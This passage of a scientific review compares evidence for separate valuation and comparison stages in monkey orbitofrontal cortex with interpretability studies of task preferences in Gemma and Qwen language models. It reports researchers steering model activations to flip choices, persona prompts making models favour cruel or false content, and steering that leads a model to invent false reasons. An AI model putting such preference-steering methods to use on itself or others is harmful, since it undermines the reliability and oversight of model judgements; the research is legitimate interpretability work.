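This is close to the evidence needed for a claim about stages, because one effect involves valuation and another involves comparison. But the analysis assumes that the activity of offer value cells reflects the values the monkey uses. If those values came from elsewhere, a bias in valuation could be absent from these cells' activity.

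The evidence that the second offer was not worth more to the monkeys is also a negative result, and the analysis may not have been very sensitive. Even the weakening of the offer value signals was borderline, with p-values of 0.06 and 0.02 on two tests. The analysis could easily have missed a small effect of order on the same cells.

### Accounts without a separate valuation stage

Hayden and Niv, in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (2021), argue that the brain usually chooses without computing values, though they accept that it can compute them when it needs to. They define value as a single number for an item's worth, on a scale that applies to all goods and doesn't depend on the alternatives.

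They point out that valuation is often unnecessary. Someone choosing between an orange and a car doesn't need to know exactly what either is worth, because a thirsty person will want the orange and a person who has to travel will want the car. For closer choices, people can use simple rules such as the priority heuristic, in which they compare the options on one attribute and look at the next only if the first doesn't decide the choice. This rule reproduces many well-known patterns in human choice.

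The values people assign to options change with how researchers measure them, which suggests that people construct preferences when asked instead of retrieving stored ones. A neural signal that correlates with value may reflect something related to value, such as attention or how vigorously the animal is about to act.

Hayden and Niv propose instead that animals learn policies directly. This is plausible for highly trained animals that see the same offers over and over. It fits chosen juice cells well, and it could explain why Gardner and colleagues' rats didn't need their OFC. Offer value cells in monkeys are harder to explain this way, because they respond the same to two drops of apple juice whether the alternative is grape juice or water, even though the right policy depends on the alternative.

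In defense of the value account, Shi and colleagues argue that choices alone can't show whether people compute values, because researchers infer the values from those same choices. They consider neurons whose firing rises in proportion to the values powerful independent evidence. This argument is weaker when only the number of drops varies and stronger when satiety or effort also changes the value. The stimulation experiments also test for causal effects, not only correlations.

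Barack (2025), in *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology*, describes how the value account has adapted to evidence from brain damage. Monkeys without a working OFC can still learn which objects bring rewards, a surprising result if the area stores values. But when they have eaten their fill of one food, they keep choosing objects that lead to it. Padoa-Schioppa replies that the values animals use to choose are, in principle, unrelated to the values they use to learn.

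Another reply distinguishes between updating a value and using it. Barack cites an experiment in which researchers silenced parts of the central OFC before or after monkeys ate their fill of one food. Silencing the posterior part affected later choices only if it was done before the meal, when the monkeys needed to update the food's value. Silencing the anterior part affected them only if it was done after the meal, when the monkeys needed to use the new value. The experiment is good evidence that updating a value and using it are separate steps. It doesn't separate valuation from comparison, because using a value to choose involves both retrieving it and comparing it.

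Barack also discusses a rival theory in which the OFC tracks an animal's situation, such as which rule currently applies. Some researchers have combined the two views by treating value as one part of the situation the OFC tracks. The OFC would then still provide values for choice, but valuation would not be its only function.

Yoo and Hayden (2018) question the idea of separate stages more directly. They propose that information about options gradually becomes information about actions as it passes through a series of brain areas. Each area would contain a mixture of the two, with more information about options in the early areas and more about actions in the later ones. No area would hold finished values for another to compare.

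The similarity between the OFC and the striatum in Gore and colleagues' rats fits this account well. The contrast between areas was sharper in the monkey study of action costs, where the OFC represented offer values but not the direction of the eye movement, while the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex represented the eye movement but not offer values. This looks more like a division of labour, but a gradual transformation would also produce large differences between areas far apart in the series, and two areas aren't enough to tell a sudden change from a gradual one.

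### Which conditions for a stage are met

The evidence that value is present in the monkey OFC is strong. Chosen-value cells encode the value of different juices on a common scale, and offer signals change with effort and satiety as well as amount. In rodents the evidence is weaker, because OFC neurons often represent sides or single attributes.

The condition on order is easiest to meet when the offers come in sequence, because neurons can then signal the value of the first offer before the monkey has seen the second. Ballesta and colleagues also chose the amounts so that the monkey would take most first offers on some trials and wait for something better on others, which made it less likely to decide early. When both offers appear at once, it is much less clear that valuation finishes before comparison starts.

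Stimulation experiments in monkeys show that choices depend on activity in the OFC. They don't show that the brain computes choices from complete values, because the offers differed only in the type and amount of juice. Evidence that valuation and comparison can change separately is still tentative. It depends mainly on the unusual pattern of results at different currents, on flavour preferences in rats, and on biases whose source Shi and colleagues inferred from recordings.

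A stricter experiment would apply the damage test for Systems A and B. It would vary the amount and probability of each juice and disrupt only the cells that signal the value of one of them. If these cells form a valuation stage, the monkey should become less sensitive to both attributes of that juice, but not to those of the other. An electrode cannot disrupt only these cells if they are mixed with the cells for the other juice, so researchers would need a way to select neurons by what they respond to.

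## Worked case: task preferences in a language model

Disrupting one option without the other is easier in a language model than in the orbitofrontal cortex, because each option has its own words in the prompt. A researcher can edit the activations at those words without editing the rest.

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) used decoding to study how Google's Gemma-3-27B and Alibaba's larger Qwen-3.5-122B choose between tasks. In both models they found what they call a preference vector, a direction in the residual stream that tracks the model's preferences. In Gemma, pushing activations along this direction also changes what the model chooses.

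### Turning choices into utilities

The method starts from choices, as it does with monkeys. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer. One outcome was receiving a pet parrot, and another was AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They put each question in both orders, because a model may favour whichever option comes first. They then treated the worth of each option x as a random quantity with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), so that

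P(choose x over y) = Φ([μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)])

where Φ again converts a score into a probability. If two options have means of 1.5 and 0.5 and both variances are 1, the score is 0.71 and the model should pick the better option 76% of the time. The researchers look for the means and variances that best fit the choices, and the means serve as utilities.

The formula fitted larger models better, and in the largest ones fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes gave circular preferences. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that these models have acquired value systems that may guide their decisions. But System B, with a little noise added to its final sum, would fit the formula perfectly without valuing any option. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, similarly distinguishes a utility scale that reflects a model's preferences from one that generates them. Choices alone can establish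 only that a scale reflects the model's preferences.

Gilg and colleagues fitted utilities to a language model's choices among 6,000 tasks, including real requests to chatbots, competition mathematics problems and harmful requests. These tasks form about 18 million possible pairs, so the researchers tested only a subset, using an algorithm designed to select informative comparisons.

### Reading preference from one task at a time

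They then gave the model single tasks, with no alternative and no request to choose, and recorded the residual stream around the end of the user's message. A linear probe learned to predict utilities from 4,000 of the tasks. To test it on unseen topics, they trained it on 13 topics and applied it to a fourteenth, and repeated this for every topic. The table gives the correlations between predicted and fitted utilities:

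| Model | New tasks | New topics |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.867 | 0.834 |
| Qwen-3.5-122B | 0.943 | 0.872 |

Squaring these figures gives the share of variance that a linear prediction can explain. For Gemma, this is 75% on new tasks and 70% on new topics. The small drop suggests that the probe learned more than the model's preferences among topics.

As a baseline, the researchers trained a second linear probe on the output of a text encoder, a separate model that turns a passage into a vector that summarises it. The probe on the model's own activations did better in both language models, especially on new topics. Preference is thus easier to decode from the activations than from this encoder's output. However, Gemma's activations may simply represent tasks in more detail, since Gemma has 27 billion parameters and the encoder has 8 billion.

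Because each prompt contains only one task, the probe can't be reading the result of a comparison between tasks. But it could still be computing the task's value itself. Gemma might separately represent that a task is harmful, that it is difficult and that it calls for a long answer, and the probe could add these up with suitable weights, as a decoder can with the inputs that System B carries forward.

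In a further test, the researchers removed the probe's direction from Gemma's activations, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated the process. The new probes were almost as accurate as the first on familiar topics but much worse on new ones. The first direction therefore captures something that topics have in common. That could be value, or a general feature such as harmfulness, which means much the same thing in every topic.

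### Evaluation or description?

If the probe only describes tasks, its score for a task should stay the same when the model's preferences change. Gilg and colleagues changed Gemma's preferences by telling it to play a character who enjoys cruelty. Harmful requests scored 4.52 lower than harmless rewrites of them without this persona, and 1.15 higher with it. With the text encoder, the difference stayed negative, so the words of the prompt and the request were not enough to reverse it.

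This is the most striking result in the paper, but the sign reversed only in Gemma, and only when the researchers read the probe at the end of the assistant's turn, which they had filled in themselves. At the end of the user's turn, where they had trained Gemma's probe, the gap shrank towards zero without reversing. In Qwen, the gap shrank at both places.

Smaller changes to the prompt give more consistent evidence. In one test, a ten-sentence biography ended by saying that the character either was fascinated by TED talks on AI or found them painfully dull. The researchers ranked 50 tasks by how much their scores differed between the two versions. The matching task came first in 36 of 40 comparisons for Gemma and 26 of 28 for Qwen. Both versions mention the same subject, so the probe can't have been responding to the mention alone.

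Another test bears more directly on how value is put together. The prompt said, for example, that the model loved cheese and found mathematics tedious, and the task was a mathematics problem about cheese. Changes in the probe's score correlated at 0.88 with changes in the model's choices. The score therefore reflects both the subject and the type of task, in roughly the same proportions as the choices do. This is the expected result if the probe reads a value that the model has computed, but also if the probe itself adds two separate signals.

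The score still contains some description. When the researchers applied a probe trained on one persona to another, its predictions correlated at 0.43 with the preferences of the persona the model was playing and at 0.67 with those of the training persona. (These averages exclude the default assistant.) When they fine-tuned Qwen to be sadistic, instead of prompting it, the assistant's probe correlated at −0.10 with the new preferences. If the model has a general value signal, this probe doesn't find it in every version of the model.

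### Steering one task against the other

To test whether the direction affects choice, the researchers put two tasks in the prompt and edited Gemma's activations at layer 23. They added the probe's direction at the words of one task and subtracted it at the words of the other. They tested 150 pairs of tasks and varied the size of the edit up to 6% of the typical length of an activation vector. Gemma chose a task about 1% of the time with the strongest edit against it and about 99% of the time with the strongest edit in its favour.

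The researchers had picked layer 23 using a smaller set of pairs that overlapped with these, but that selection can't explain an effect this large. Under the evil persona, the edit could make Gemma choose the harmless task of a pair, against the character's stated tastes, so it doesn't simply make Gemma follow its instructions more closely.

Editing only one task had a smaller effect, with a swing of about 50 percentage points. When both tasks were harmless, nearly all of the swing came from subtracting the direction, and adding it did little. If the edit changed a value that Gemma then compared with another, we would expect adding and subtracting to have similarly large effects on evenly matched tasks. The values of pleasant tasks may already be near the top of their range, or subtracting the direction may also interfere with how the model processes the task.

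In Qwen, where the probe was more accurate, steering hardly worked. The largest swing at a comparable strength was 6 points, and edits up to 40 times larger never produced more than 17 points. This was a pilot with only ten pairs of tasks. Qwen also sends each token through a few of many specialised subnetworks, which may make it harder to steer with a single direction. As with the Pythia models, the failure is stronger evidence against this direction as a way to control choice than against the presence of a value signal.

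### Why steering and decoding peak in different layers

In Gemma, steering works best at layer 23, but the probe generalises best at layer 32. A third experiment helps to explain the gap. The researchers showed Gemma the same two tasks in the opposite order and copied its activations at the end of the user's turn into the original prompt. The results fall into a sequence:

| Layers of Gemma | What happens |
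|---|---|
| 2 | The probe already reaches a correlation of about 0.6 |
| 17–26 | Steering at the tasks' words changes the choice |
| 26–35 | The probe at the end of the user's turn is at its best |
| 28–34 | Copying activations at the end of the user's turn reverses most choices |
| 35 onwards | Copying these activations has almost no effect |

Steering can work only while later layers still need to draw information from the tasks' words. The decline after layer 26 suggests that by then most of the relevant information has moved to the end of the user's turn. Similarly, in mice, the timing of the last laser pulse that impaired performance showed when the visual cortex made its contribution.

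The start of the window is harder to interpret. In roughly the first 17 layers, the probe's direction is almost perpendicular to its direction in later layers, so an early edit may fail because it uses the wrong direction. Therefore, although Gemma still uses this information at the tasks' words at layer 23, that is not necessarily the layer where it computes the tasks' values. The probe's accuracy does not identify that layer either, because accuracy rises smoothly from layer 2.

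Layer 32 isn't where the model uses the decoded information either. When Gemma has to choose between tasks, the end of the user's turn seems to hold the outcome by that layer. Both prompts in the copying experiment contained the same two tasks, so if Gemma prefers the same task in either order, only information about position can make it switch. The particular tasks also matter. In a smaller set of prompts, copying reversed 84% of choices, but only 31% when the researchers replaced both tasks with unrelated ones. The probe at layer 32 was trained on single tasks, so it may be reading a summary of the task from the position that holds the choice when there is one.

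Bianco and Shiller (2026), in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, found a wider gap in decisions about pain and pleasure. A linear probe could separate the two perfectly from the first layers, where much of the difference is already present in the words themselves, but steering had its largest effect in late layers.

### Does the model value each task and then compare?

The evidence supports a signal that tracks Gemma's preferences across many changes of context and can shift its choices. Williams considers this the strongest evidence so far that a language model uses something like a common scale of value when it decides. But steering also shifts choices in System B, and the edit at one task's words may raise several separate attributes instead of one finished value.

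The ablation results make a single value signal less likely. When the researchers removed the direction from every token, Gemma made the same choice on 98% to 99% of pairs, even when they removed it at layer 23. If Gemma compared values that lay only along this direction, removing it would have left nothing to compare. Removing a random direction changed more choices, leaving 75% to 96% the same. Gilg and colleagues suggest that the choice depends on many directions, and acknowledge that removing one direction out of 5,376 may be too small an intervention.

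The size of the steering edit could help reconcile the two results. In a space with 5,376 dimensions, the component of an activation along a random direction is typically 1.4% of the activation's length. An edit of 6% is more than four times that. If tasks naturally differ only slightly along the preference vector, ablation would remove a weak signal that Gemma can function without, while steering would create a strong one that rarely occurs otherwise. Measuring how far apart liked and disliked tasks normally lie along the vector would test this explanation.

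It is also unclear whether Gemma gives a task the same value when it appears alone as when it appears beside another. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) asked ten models how they would feel about gaining or losing sums of money. Their ratings followed a strongly curved function of the amount when they rated each outcome alone, and a nearly straight line when they compared outcomes. The study concludes that models construct such valuations when asked, rather than retrieving stored ones. If Gemma values tasks in the same way, the score that the probe reads from a single task may not be the quantity that Gemma compares.

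### An axis for both "good" and "true"

The preference vector might also represent something broader than value. Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, asked Qwen2.5-14B whether it supported statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option." They found the direction in which its activations at layer 28 varied most. A statement's position along this direction correlated at 0.89 with the model's answer. They call this direction the valence-assent axis because it seems to encode both how good something is and whether the model accepts a claim as true.

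To compare it with other judgements, they derived one axis from judgements of whether words were positive or negative, and another from judgements of simple facts, such as whether "a" comes before "b". Positions along the original axis correlated at 0.964 with the first and 0.995 with the second. These figures somewhat exaggerate the similarity, because positions along any two axes that cleanly separate true statements from false ones will correlate strongly, even if the axes have nothing else in common.

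The steering results are more informative. Pushing activations along the axis changed how the model classified the sentiment of news headlines. Steering against the correct answer to a factual question often led the model to invent false reasons for the wrong one. Steering had similar effects on judgements in all eight models tested. However, *Negative Before Positive* reports that models process bad news in early layers and good news in middle to late ones, which is hard to reconcile with a single axis at one depth.

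Gemma's preference vector shows signs of the same mixture. Gilg and colleagues trained the probe on choices between tasks, but it also scored true claims higher than false ones, by 1.9 standard deviations. When the prompt told Gemma that it was a compulsive liar, false claims scored higher by about the same amount. A signal for what the current character would endorse could explain both these scores and the results on tasks. Endorsing a task may be a way of valuing it, or it may be closer to deciding to say yes.

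Lu and colleagues steered the model by adding their axis at every token. If a system chooses by comparing two values, raising both by the same amount does not change its choice. Consistent with this, the edit had no significant effect on choices between neutral words such as "apple" and "banana". It did shift choices between words such as "correct" and "incorrect", which suggests that it favours positive answers. Gilg and colleagues applied their edits to particular tasks, so their results are better evidence about how a model chooses between options.

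### Experiments that would decide

One test would be to tell the model at the start of the prompt that it must pick the task it likes less. If the preference vector carries value, each task should keep roughly the same score, and raising a task's score should now make the model less likely to pick it. If the vector instead represents something like "this is the one to pick", raising the score should still make the model more likely to pick the task. The first result would also come close to meeting the last condition for a stage, because the comparison would have changed while the values stayed the same.

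Task order allows another test, because Gemma processes the first task's words without access to the second's. Only the second task's score can therefore reflect the other task. A researcher could put the same task second in two prompts, once after an appealing task and once after a tedious one. If its score changes, the signal already contains some comparison.

We can test whether the model combines a task's attributes by giving it preferences that depend on the combination. For example, a persona might love mathematics problems about cheese and poems about anything else, but dislike poems about cheese and all other mathematics problems. This is XOR again, so neither a weighted sum of subject and type nor a comparison of one attribute at a time gives the right preference. If the existing probe followed these preferences without retraining, and steering along it still worked, the model would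 very probably have combined the attributes before choosing, though it might still use a simpler method for ordinary tasks.

The damage test for Systems A and B is more direct here. Researchers could apply it around layers 26 to 30, where information from the two tasks seems to come together. They would need to remove a group of directions, since removing one had little effect, and set the activations along them to their average values to avoid abnormal activations. If Gemma assigns each task a value before comparing them, this damage could make it ignore one task entirely. If it compares the tasks one attribute at a time, the damage should instead make it ignore one attribute, such as difficulty, in both tasks.

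*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) traces such steps in two smaller models answering multiple-choice questions. The researchers probed the models after each option, after the last option, and just before the answer. At the end of each option, a probe could predict whether the model would select it, and right after the last option, a probe could identify the position of the selected one. By shuffling the letters that labelled the options, the researchers found that the model computed the answer letter only later.

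They also patched the directions that their probes used. The probe could read the winner signal right after the last option, but patching it there had almost no effect. Patching it became effective only at the final token before the answer. Patching the signal for a single option influenced the answer, but only when the researchers matched options by letter instead of by content. Experiments that patch values between tasks therefore need to vary the tasks and their labels separately. Otherwise, researchers could mistake a signal attached to the label "Task A" for the value of the task itself.
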